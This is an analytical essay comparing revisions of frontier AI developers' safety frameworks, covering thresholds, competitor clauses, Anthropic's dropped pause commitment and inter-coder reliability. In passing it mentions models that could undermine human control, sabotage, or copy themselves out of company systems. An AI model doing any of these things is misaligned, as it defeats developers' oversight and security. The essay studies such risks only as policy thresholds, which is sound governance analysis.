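Developers would then have to describe the direction of their own changes, and they may describe it favorably. Four of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog begin with the word "Clarify". One of these covers the clause on adjusting safeguards after a competitor's release. It uses the phrase "maintaining responsible safeguards", from which a reader would hardly learn that OpenAI may now require less of itself. Zhu nevertheless counts the change as announced, and cites that item. If developers had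 to print the old and new wording side by side, as Zhu does in his data, readers could judge the direction for themselves.

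## Comparing thresholds and required safeguards

A single label such as "weakened" can miss part of how a developer has changed a threshold. One edit can make safeguards start sooner, make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and reduce what the developer must do once it has.

### Three properties of a threshold

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a practical virology exam. Raising the threshold to 80% makes it less stringent, because models can be more capable before they need the safeguards. Replacing the score with "expert-level knowledge of virology" makes the threshold less precise and may also change how stringent it is. Keeping the 60% threshold but changing "must add safeguards" to "will consider safeguards" weakens the safeguard requirement.

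A reader can compare the stringency of the old and new thresholds by imagining several models near them and asking which thresholds each model would cross. If every model that crosses the old threshold also crosses the new one, and some cross only the new one, safeguards start earlier. If one model crosses only the old threshold and another crosses only the new one, the new threshold is not simply higher or lower than the old one.

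To judge how precise a threshold is, the reader can imagine giving the same test results to two competent outsiders and asking each whether the model has crossed it. They might disagree about the measurements, which better data can resolve, or about what the threshold's wording means, which only the developer can resolve.

A reader can test what a threshold requires by assuming everyone agrees the model has crossed it, then listing what the company must do, by when, and who must approve it.

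### Google DeepMind's rewritten thresholds

Google DeepMind rewrote its thresholds for misuse and AI research in version 3.0. Zhu records that the company described the definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement, but Stelling and colleagues list the same definitions under "reduced precision". Google DeepMind credited the revision as a whole partly to experience with earlier versions. The table below compares the texts of versions 2.0 and 3.0.

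| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | When it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significant help for low-resourced actors with dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm at a severe scale | Probably earlier |
| Cyberattacks | Either drastically cheaper attacks on poorly protected organisations, or high-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost or less | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Earlier for some models, later for others |
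| Faster AI research | The model can speed up AI progress substantially ("e.g. 2x") over 2020–2024 rates, or has done so | The model has sped up AI progress substantially over "historical rates" | Later |
| Automated AI research | Automates the whole research pipeline at a competitive cost | Automates the work of "any team of researchers at Google" improving AI, at a similar cost | Earlier or about the same |

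Version 3.0 removes the number from the threshold for accelerating AI research, but the change from "can or has been used" to "has been used" probably matters more. If Google trained a model that could double the pace of AI research but had not yet used it, the model would cross the old threshold but not the new one. The recommended protection against theft could therefore come late, because a model crosses the new threshold only after it has accelerated research.

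The new wording is partly defensible. Nobody can easily measure what a model could do for research until researchers use it, and Google DeepMind doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It therefore treats its own rate of progress as useful evidence. It also sets alert thresholds, which are internal warning levels that a model is meant to reach before the real threshold. These could close much of the gap, but the framework gives no values for them, and the company can adjust them without publishing a revision.

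The old "2x" figure was less precise than it looks, because Google DeepMind offered it as an example and did not define how to measure AI progress. Under Zhu's rule on examples, dropping it would not by itself be a material change. He still codes the new wording as a weakening, which seems right because it also drops the word "can" and the fixed comparison period.

Without the fixed period, AI that speeds up research gradually can raise the baseline against which the company measures it. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 1 point a year in 2020–2024, by 1.6 points in a later year and by 2.2 points in the year after that. Measured against 2020–2024, progress has sped up 2.2 times, so the model responsible has crossed the threshold. If "historical rates" means the previous year, progress has sped up only about 1.4 times.

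The new cyber threshold is easier to cross in some cases and harder in others. A model that automates cheap attacks on small firms with weak defences would have crossed one of the old thresholds, but it may not cross the new one, which requires high-impact attacks and severe harm. The new threshold could well cover a model that makes attacks on power grids five times cheaper, which would have fallen short of the old tenfold mark.

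The baseline for cyber also changed, which Stelling and colleagues do not mention. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind compared high-impact attacks with what an attacker could do using AI tools from 2024. In version 3.0, it compares them with what an attacker could do without any generative AI. If an attack costs $1 million without AI, $400,000 with 2024 tools and $80,000 with the new model, the new model cuts the cost fivefold against the old baseline and 12.5-fold against the new one. The same model therefore looks more dangerous under version 3.0.

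For CBRN weapons, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework adds attackers with moderate resources and drops the words "significantly" and "substantial", so read literally, it covers more models. But outsiders would find it much harder to agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold, because the framework does not include the company's reference scenarios or quantify "severe". Under version 2.0, they could at least have tested how well a model helped with dual-use laboratory protocols.

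The threshold for automated research is ambiguous in a different way. If "any team" means at least one team, a model could cross the threshold long before it automated the whole pipeline. If it means every team, the threshold has changed little.

"Sharpened" is a defensible description in one sense, because the new misuse thresholds refer to the harm itself. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind admitted that it was unclear how far its thresholds would translate into real harm. However, testers can measure a skill before release more easily than they can estimate expected harm. Version 2.0 also described its thresholds as deliberately conservative, and version 3.0 does not.

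### What must happen after a model crosses

Comparing only the definitions of thresholds can miss changes in the responses they trigger. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds kept almost the same wording through three versions of its framework, but the planned response changed. The threshold applies when a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. In version 3.0, the company became more tentative about automated monitoring as the response. In version 3.1, it promised periodic risk assessments for such models, with extra safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

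For misuse and research thresholds, version 3.0 is stricter because it requires an approved safety case before any external deployment. Version 2.0 required one only before general availability, which meant public release for production use without significant restrictions, so the company could have given selected customers a preview without one. Stelling and colleagues leave this change out of their list.

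Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework requires less of the company after release. It makes updates to safety cases optional and removes a list of information to use when reviewing safeguards: misuse incidents, continued testing, statistics from monitoring and escalation processes, and updated threat models. It now refers only to "post-market monitoring". The old passage was fairly soft, since it said the company "should" review safeguards periodically and gave the sources as examples, but an outsider could still have asked whether the company had looked at each one.

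The three named councils are a similar case. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised that "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council would approve the response plan for a model that set off an alert. Version 3.0 does not require anyone to approve that plan. Safety cases went to an unnamed body in version 2.0 and still do in version 3.0, which calls it an "appropriate governance function". The AGI Safety Council also no longer has an explicit duty to review how the company carries out the framework, although Google DeepMind now promises to assess its own adherence at least once a year.

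In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would deem the risk from a model above a misuse or research threshold acceptable "if, for example", its safeguards met certain conditions. The words "for example" weakened the link between thresholds and consequences because, read strictly, they made those conditions only one way to reach that judgment. The company deleted them in version 3.1, which made the conditions binding.

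### Meta's rule for high-risk models

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk, and labelled the high level "Do not release". The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces that label with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta discloses the change in its changelog.

The old rule may have been less absolute than it sounds. Meta also planned to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, a level at which it could release models. It did not explain whether a model kept its high rating after safeguards reduced the risk. If it did, the rule banned releasing the model. If Meta could then rate the model as moderate, the old rule allowed roughly what the new one does.

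In version 2, Meta removes this ambiguity by rating a model before it adds safeguards and assessing the remaining risk separately. It also promises to publish evidence for that assessment. The consequence is weaker if the old rule was a ban, but outsiders now have a better chance of checking whether Meta followed the rule.

Version 2 of Meta's framework replaces "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level. Meta still promises to continue development only once safeguards have reduced the risk to the moderate level. Under the old version, if Meta found other barriers to a catastrophe, it could also add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and reassess the model, which might then drop from critical to high. The table in version 2 doesn't include this step.

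Meanwhile, Meta lowered the critical threshold. In version 1.1, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model. In version 2, it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also used to exclude outcomes that people could already achieve with existing tools. Its baseline is now what they could achieve without general-purpose AI, so it no longer excludes an outcome because a competitor's model already makes it possible.

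### When a vaguer threshold triggers earlier

A revision that replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" makes the threshold vaguer, but the new threshold almost certainly covers more models. Any model that is essential to a scenario also contributes substantially to it, as do many models that aren't essential. Whenever the new wording covers everything the old wording did, the threshold triggers at least as early, however vague it is.

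Adding a lower threshold while keeping the old one has the same effect. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a CBRN level for "significant but not severe" harm below its existing one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. The new level is therefore imprecise, but adding it cannot delay the safeguards attached to the old one.

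A threshold can also trigger early if the company has to show that a danger is absent. Google DeepMind's threshold on undermining human control applies when the company "cannot rule out" the danger. The same review calls this definition "notably vague", and it is hard to know which tests would rule the danger out. Taken literally, though, the definition means that a model crosses the threshold when evidence is missing, so poor tests should lead to earlier safeguards.

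These arguments don't work for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. "Sufficient uplift" could mean making attacks three times cheaper or thirty times cheaper, and the old tenfold mark lies between the two. The company decides which meaning applies, and it has a commercial reason to choose a lenient one when safeguards are expensive. It is fairest to treat the strictness of such a threshold as unknown until the company applies it to a real model.

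### Clauses about competitors

Marginal-risk clauses let a developer consider what competitors' models already make possible. They can change what happens when a model crosses a threshold, even if the threshold stays the same. The table draws on Stelling and colleagues for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and on Zhu for version 3.0.

| Framework | What competitors have done | What the company may then do |
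|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 | Released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Released similarly capable models with few safeguards or weaker security | Count this in favour of release, or accept weaker security |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Gone ahead without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Caught up, so that Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | End a delay it had begun for safety reasons |

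OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because it requires a public announcement. Google DeepMind promises no announcement and may treat security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models. Anthropic's later clause differs from the others because it came with the removal of the company's unilateral pause commitment and makes the length of a delay depend on competitors.

Stelling and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's version 2.0 contained no provision of this kind. That is right for release decisions but not for the framework as a whole. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 no longer contains this broad reservation. Version 2.0 also let the company lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably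 caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 requires only that the other models "have weaker security applied", even if they have visibly caused harm.

The case for these clauses is strongest when the competitor's safeguards are very poor. Suppose a rival's model refuses one dangerous request in ten, and a new, equally capable model refuses nine in ten. If the refusals are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds with probability

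1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91

Suppose an attacker tries a harmful request once on a rival's model, which refuses one in ten such requests, and once on a company's new model, which refuses nine in ten. If the refusals are independent, the new model raises the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 91%. Loosening the new model to refuse only five in ten would raise that chance to 95%. But if the rival's model also refuses nine in ten, the same loosening raises the attacker's chance from 19% to 55%. A company that relies on a clause allowing it to loosen its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker therefore needs good evidence of how weak the competitor's safeguards are.

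Developers also worry about falling behind competitors. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies that fall behind may also have less influence over how the technology develops.

The main objection is that each company's safeguards become part of the baseline for every other company. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, others can follow. Two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards and describe their own added risk as small, while the total risk stayed high. If the first company to lower its safeguards later fixed its model, a company that had lowered its own in response would become the attacker's best option. None of the clauses in the table, as described, requires a company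 to restore its safeguards once the competitor improves.

The argument also works poorly for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a dangerous model at another company does not make Google's own any safer. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since its framework leaves competitors' models out of the factors for releasing a model above its research thresholds, but the framework still lets the company match competitors' security for such models.

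### Comparing the safeguards themselves

Developers describe safeguards as named measures, as security levels or as goals. A named measure is the easiest to check. In version 1.1, Meta limited access to a high-risk model to "a core research team", and an auditor could have checked who had access. In version 2, Meta promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls". The purpose is still to prevent theft and tampering, but a company could start such protocols and still leave many people with access.

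A commitment to a security goal can be stricter than a commitment to a list of measures. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced "Security Level 2+", meant to address insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The framework lists background checks, sandboxes for untrusted inputs and round-the-clock incident response as examples of what this may involve. If the company had promised only those measures, it could carry them all out and keep its promise even if a criminal group stole the model weights, but the theft would mean it had failed to meet the goal. A goal also still applies when attackers find a method that the listed measures don't address.

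A goal can commit a company to less than a list of measures does if it names no attacker, no test and no judge outside the company. Google DeepMind's promise in version 3.0 to reduce risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk" has this problem. It would be hard to describe a result that clearly broke it. When a revision replaces measures with a goal, readers can test the goal by trying to describe an event that would show the company had missed it. If they can't think of one, the safeguard has probably become weaker, even if the goal sounds more ambitious.

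Security levels fall between the two. Google DeepMind takes its levels from RAND, a research organisation that ranks protections for model weights by the attackers they should withstand. In all three recent versions of its framework, it adopts RAND's goals but not its concrete measures, noting RAND's warning that the measures are not a complete standard. This is reasonable while the field changes quickly, but it means "level 2" does not guarantee any particular protection.

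A higher level also matters less if the company can set it aside. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommended level for misuse risks from 2 to 2+, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as a welcome commitment to a higher standard. But the levels are recommendations, and the company can accept less if it decides that "the level of security applied is adequate". The same revision added "mitigations already in place" to the possible grounds for that decision.

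## Close readings by independent analysts

In May 2025 Anthropic amended one footnote in its framework and narrowed the list of thieves it had to protect its model weights from. In tracing, this would count as a single weakened commitment. An analyst doing a close reading also compares the two wordings, then asks what the change would do in a plausible case, whether the developer's reason for it holds up, why it came when it did, and how the developer has treated earlier promises.

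The footnote concerned ASL-3, one of the AI Safety Levels into which Anthropic groups its safeguards. Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats ASL-3 must guard against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process model weights. After the edit, Anthropic could fail to stop an engineer with such access from copying and selling the weights, and still meet its own standard.

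Anthropic's reason was that the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing it. That is plausible, but the company also activated ASL-3 the same month. Karnofsky, who now works on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may have been clarifying an ambiguous standard, weakening a requirement it would soon have to meet, or both, a question that counting edits would not have raised.

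### What Anthropic had promised about pausing

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, is the best subject for this method. The old version opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place and sufficient.

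By 2026 Anthropic had met ASL-3, so the argument was about the next level, ASL-4, whose security was meant to stop theft by states. In version 2.2, Anthropic required at least that much security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, and expected to require it for one that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. But it had never fully defined ASL-4 or said what it would do if the safeguards came late. Any promise to pause in that case came mostly from the general commitment at the front of the document. Karnofsky nevertheless describes the old policy as one that would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown at that level.

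The old promise also had a footnote exception, the marginal-risk clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a careless competitor, but required the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. GovAI points out that this exception was broader than in version 1.0, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

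### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now include protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now starts with its current safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

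The remaining conditions for delay, in an appendix on competitors, apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The table below applies both texts to four foreseeable situations. In each, Anthropic has a dangerous model and cannot yet protect it from states or show that the risk is contained.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
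|---|---|---|
| The model is highly capable and no competitor is close | Hold back until safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or loses its lead |
| The model is highly capable, and every competitor at that level can show that its risk is contained | Hold back until safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| The model is highly capable, and a close competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | No delay required |
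| The model could help experts build new biological weapons but is not highly capable | Expected to need ASL-4 | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, with no delay required |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that the appendix has no rule for what he considers the most likely scenario, a close competitor with weak safeguards. Version 2.2 was also permissive in that scenario, so the revision changed that row less than the headlines suggested. The revision weakened the biological weapons row more, but that change attracted less attention.

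The two versions also differ when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. The new version requires it to delay because of its lead only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model, and to match competitors only if it has strong evidence that all of them are safe. Karnofsky says both things are very hard to know. When the evidence is poor, Anthropic may therefore continue, whereas the old version required it to hold back unless it could identify a careless competitor.

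In place of the old promise, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the risk anyway. Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered a highly capable model and was so heavily redacted that the public couldn't assess it. Anthropic widened this a little in version 3.2, which lets the Trust request a review.

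Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Some are easier to reach than others. By April 2026 it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the timing

Anthropic's official explanation is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

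Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different account. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he presents the new version mainly as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to stop state-backed thieves by then without a pause, possibly one lasting years, or security restrictive enough to have a similar effect. That level of security was so remote a goal that staff worked towards it with less urgency than they had shown for ASL-3.

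If Anthropic dropped its promise because of competition, it should restore the promise once competitors accept similar terms, and the appendix on competitors is the most important part of the new text. If the promise was badly designed, there is less reason to restore it. Karnofsky expects the appendix to do little good or harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the appendix.

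The timing of version 3.0 looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites estimates from Opus 4.6 and other AI models that Opus 4.6 would have added between 9% and 30% to the pace of progress, though he suspects the true figure is higher.

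Crossing the old threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, but not a pause. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 added a sabotage threshold that systems with only moderate autonomy can reach. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. The timing is decent evidence that approaching thresholds shaped the new policy, as Karnofsky admits, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted to escape what this one threshold required.

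### How analysts judged the rewrite

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI judged the new version mostly by its likely consequences. They concluded that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that competitors would copy the looser commitments but not the Risk Reports. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Their first reaction was negative, but it became more positive as they gave more weight to the reports, which cover internal models, and to the fact that no existing safeguard had been lowered. Their overall verdict still depended on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies responded.

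In his first post, Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had broken its word. He concluded that it had, that people had relied on that word, and that the company should lose trust even if the change was right. In his second post, he assessed version 3.0 on its own and found nothing in it that could stop a release. The central test is whether Anthropic has a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic decides what counts as strong. He also noticed that two smaller commitments seemed to have been dropped without replacement: preparing for emergencies, including through exercises, and notifying the US government when a model needed more than the basic safeguards.

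Chris Painter of METR was more concerned with whether the public would get a warning. He liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm, a "frog-boiling" effect. He also saw the rewrite as evidence that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models.

Some of the most useful judgments came from people who conceded a point to the other side. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for making the promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, accepted that in 2023 and 2024 he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than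 they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgment.

### Does dropping an unlikely promise weaken a framework?

Nearly everyone in this dispute doubted that Anthropic's policy would have made it pause for long. Karnofsky doesn't believe a policy would make any frontier company do so. The participants disagree about what follows from that.

On one view, very little protection was lost, because a promise that the company will break when keeping it becomes too burdensome prevents no harm at that moment. Until then, the promise does damage by leading outsiders to plan around a pause that isn't coming and putting staff under pressure not to report danger. GovAI describes three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and really pause, which Anthropic thinks would mean losing its influence. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its own contribution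 to the risk was small. GovAI prefers the third option, which is to drop the promise and explain why.

Karnofsky also argues that a company that paused without being able to show that the risk was either low or high would look deluded and encourage its competitors. His example is Anthropic, which activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

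The opposing view is that a promise can work even if the developer will probably break it. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic pauses when it should if it has made the promise, and *q* the chance if it hasn't. The promise raises the chance of a pause by *p* − *q*. Suppose *p* is 15% and *q* is 5%. Anthropic would break its promise 85% of the time, but a pause would still be three times as likely with the promise as without it. To show that nothing was lost, the company's defenders need to show that *p* is about equal to *q*, not just that *p* is small.

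A promise can also change behaviour before it falls due. The best evidence comes from Karnofsky, who believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse as it did without something very much like the old policy. He credits the effect mostly to a public goal that leadership backed, and thinks such a goal can have much the same force without the threat of a pause. He may be right, but he concedes that the question is open, and the success he describes happened while the threat was in place.

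Incentives are also a problem. If a developer can withdraw any promise by admitting that it wouldn't have kept it, it risks almost nothing by making promises. Anthropic benefited from the promise it withdrew. According to Habryka, its employees cited the policy when he challenged them about the company's role in advancing AI. Critics who accept that Anthropic should have changed course can still reasonably insist on a penalty, since otherwise the next developer has little reason to be careful about what it promises.

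GovAI's three options leave out at least one alternative. Anthropic could have introduced the Risk Reports and roadmap but kept the old commitment until it needed the exception. Karnofsky considered something like this and says it would not obviously have been wrong. He objects that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and that using the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap such commitments whenever they became inconvenient. The objection about two plans is a good reason to drop the ASL-4 requirements as a working plan, but it does little to justify dropping the duty to lobby for regulation when going ahead despite high risk. Version 3.0 only requires Anthropic to report what lobbying it did.

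The new version also leaves in place some of the temptation that worried GovAI. The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when comparisons with competitors play a major role, so executives who want to avoid that step have a reason to describe the absolute risk as low. The temptation is weaker than before because no finding in a report blocks a release by itself.

Later events partly support each side. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 although no rule required it, so *q* is evidently not zero. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts. But the old promise covered training as well as release, and it gave outsiders a condition for when a pause should end, whereas Anthropic can end this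 one whenever it chooses.

The honesty argument therefore supports the view that version 3.0 is probably a better guide to what Anthropic will do. It is often used to answer a different question, which is whether version 3.0 restrains Anthropic as much as the old version did. Version 3.0 is the weaker restraint, though by less than a comparison of the two texts suggests, because part of the old version would not have restrained Anthropic in practice. The argument also excuses dropping only the promises that Anthropic could not realistically keep. Emergency exercises and a notice to the government required little effort, so if they haven't moved to the company's separate compliance framework, their removal needs another reason.

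### A charge of quiet backpedalling

A close reading can correctly identify a change but misjudge how the developer made it, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below, so it should have defined ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned this promise.

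Anthropic had dropped the commitment two months earlier, in version 2.1. Lovely later clarified that Anthropic's web page of past versions didn't highlight the change, but that a redline linked from the page discussed it. In the policy's own changelog, Anthropic says more plainly that it has decided not to maintain the commitment, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Under Zhu's rules, this change counts as announced.

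The word "quietly" was the weakest part of Lovely's article, but the substantive point still held after the correction. Anthropic went on to develop more capable models while ASL-4 was still undefined, then removed the level altogether in version 3.0.

### Where close readings go wrong

Close readers choose their own criteria, often after they have seen the text. Mowshowitz looked for something that could stop a release and GovAI looked at likely consequences, so they could agree on nearly every fact about version 3.0 and still sound opposed. Readers of OpenAI's version 2 had already split in this way. One reviewer called it clearly better, while Coggins and colleagues concluded that it guaranteed nothing. GovAI later changed its verdict even though the text was the same. Williams and Freund deserve credit for disclosing this, but nobody else can check how much weight each consideration carried.

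Striking changes also draw attention away from other changes. Anthropic changed most of its commitments in version 3.0, as Zhu's tracing shows, but most of the argument was about one of them. Thomas complained at the time that he could name three significant problems with the new policy and expected to see none of them discussed on social media. Improvements are easy to overlook too. In March 2026, GovAI updated its analysis with more information about Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, a commitment GovAI counts among the reasons to be positive.

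A close reading can catch an important one-word change that a reader looking for the headline would miss. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a side-by-side reading of the October 2024 revision, notes that Anthropic replaced "containment" with "security". Containment was supposed to cover a model copying itself out of the company's systems as well as someone stealing it. The reading adds that the old policy hadn't really required this at ASL-3, so the immediate loss was small.

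Most of the analysts also had known positions. Karnofsky was defending his own work, METR had helped invent these policies, and Mowshowitz and Habryka had criticized Anthropic before. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, and people close to the subject notice things that a neutral scorer would miss. But a verdict that is predictable from its author's name is not very informative. Habryka's remark that the old policy was unworkable is more informative than another complaint from him would have been, and the same is true of Thomas's admission about what employees had said.

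Developers sometimes act on what close readers find. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, readers pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. These thresholds are very different, since researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

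## How well raters agree, and what text can show about practice

The analysts who read version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy closely reached different verdicts, and nobody could measure how much of the difference came from the analysts themselves. Methods with written rules make that measurement possible. A method is reliable if another rater who applies the same rules to the same documents gets the same result. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

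A reliable method can still be invalid. Zhu codes mixed changes as weakenings, so two careful coders will both code Meta's new rule on high-risk models, which is a mixed change, as a weakening. Their agreement is no evidence that the rule got weaker.

### Agreement in Zhu's tracing

Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, with 0.667 as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions:

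α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The allowance for chance can make a big difference. In one of Zhu's checks, the coders agreed on 93% of commitments about whether a change was material. But about 93% of the commitments in that batch had changed materially, so two coders guessing at that rate would have agreed 87% of the time:

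0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87

Chance alone would produce 13% disagreement and the coders had 7%, so alpha is about 1 − 7/13, or 0.46. Zhu reports 0.43, and rounding probably accounts for the difference.

The table shows alpha for his main checks. The last column covers only changes where the coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent.

| Comparison | Was the change material? | Which outcome? | Was it announced? |
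|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh runs of the first coding, with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| The same three runs, with Zhu's final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Two other models on 50 commitments, with Zhu's final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| The same two models, with each other | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Blind recoding of 249 disputed commitments | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

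Coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, except on the disputed commitments, which Zhu had selected because an earlier run had produced disagreement about them. The finding that most changes were weakenings therefore depends little on who did the coding. On the sample of 50, the share of weakenings was 78% and 77% under the two other models' codes and 85% under Zhu's.

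Agreement about announcements was weaker. The two other models scored below the cut-off, but with only 33 relevant changes, the uncertainty range is about 0.3 to 0.8, so the true figure could be above or below the cut-off. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced. The models and Zhu agreed 94% of the time on whether a change was silent.

Zhu's lenient rate, the share of changes that a developer's account doesn't point to at all, fell from 53% to 30% after he re-examined the disputed commitments, mainly because he moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced. No developer's document had changed. The strict rate, which also counts partial announcements as silent, fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings fell from 77% to 75%. The lenient rate is therefore the least reliable of the three.

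Some of the agreement in the table also results from how Zhu revised his codes. He re-examined the commitments where the fresh runs disagreed with him, and changed many of his codes. Across all 710 commitments, agreement on announcements between those runs and his codes rose from about 0.70 to 0.85, partly because he had seen where they differed.

He also misdescribes one earlier round of changes. Moving 46 codes from silent to partially announced couldn't affect the strict rate, which treats both categories alike, yet he writes that this drift ran against his strict finding. The eight codes he moved from announced to partially announced raised the strict rate.

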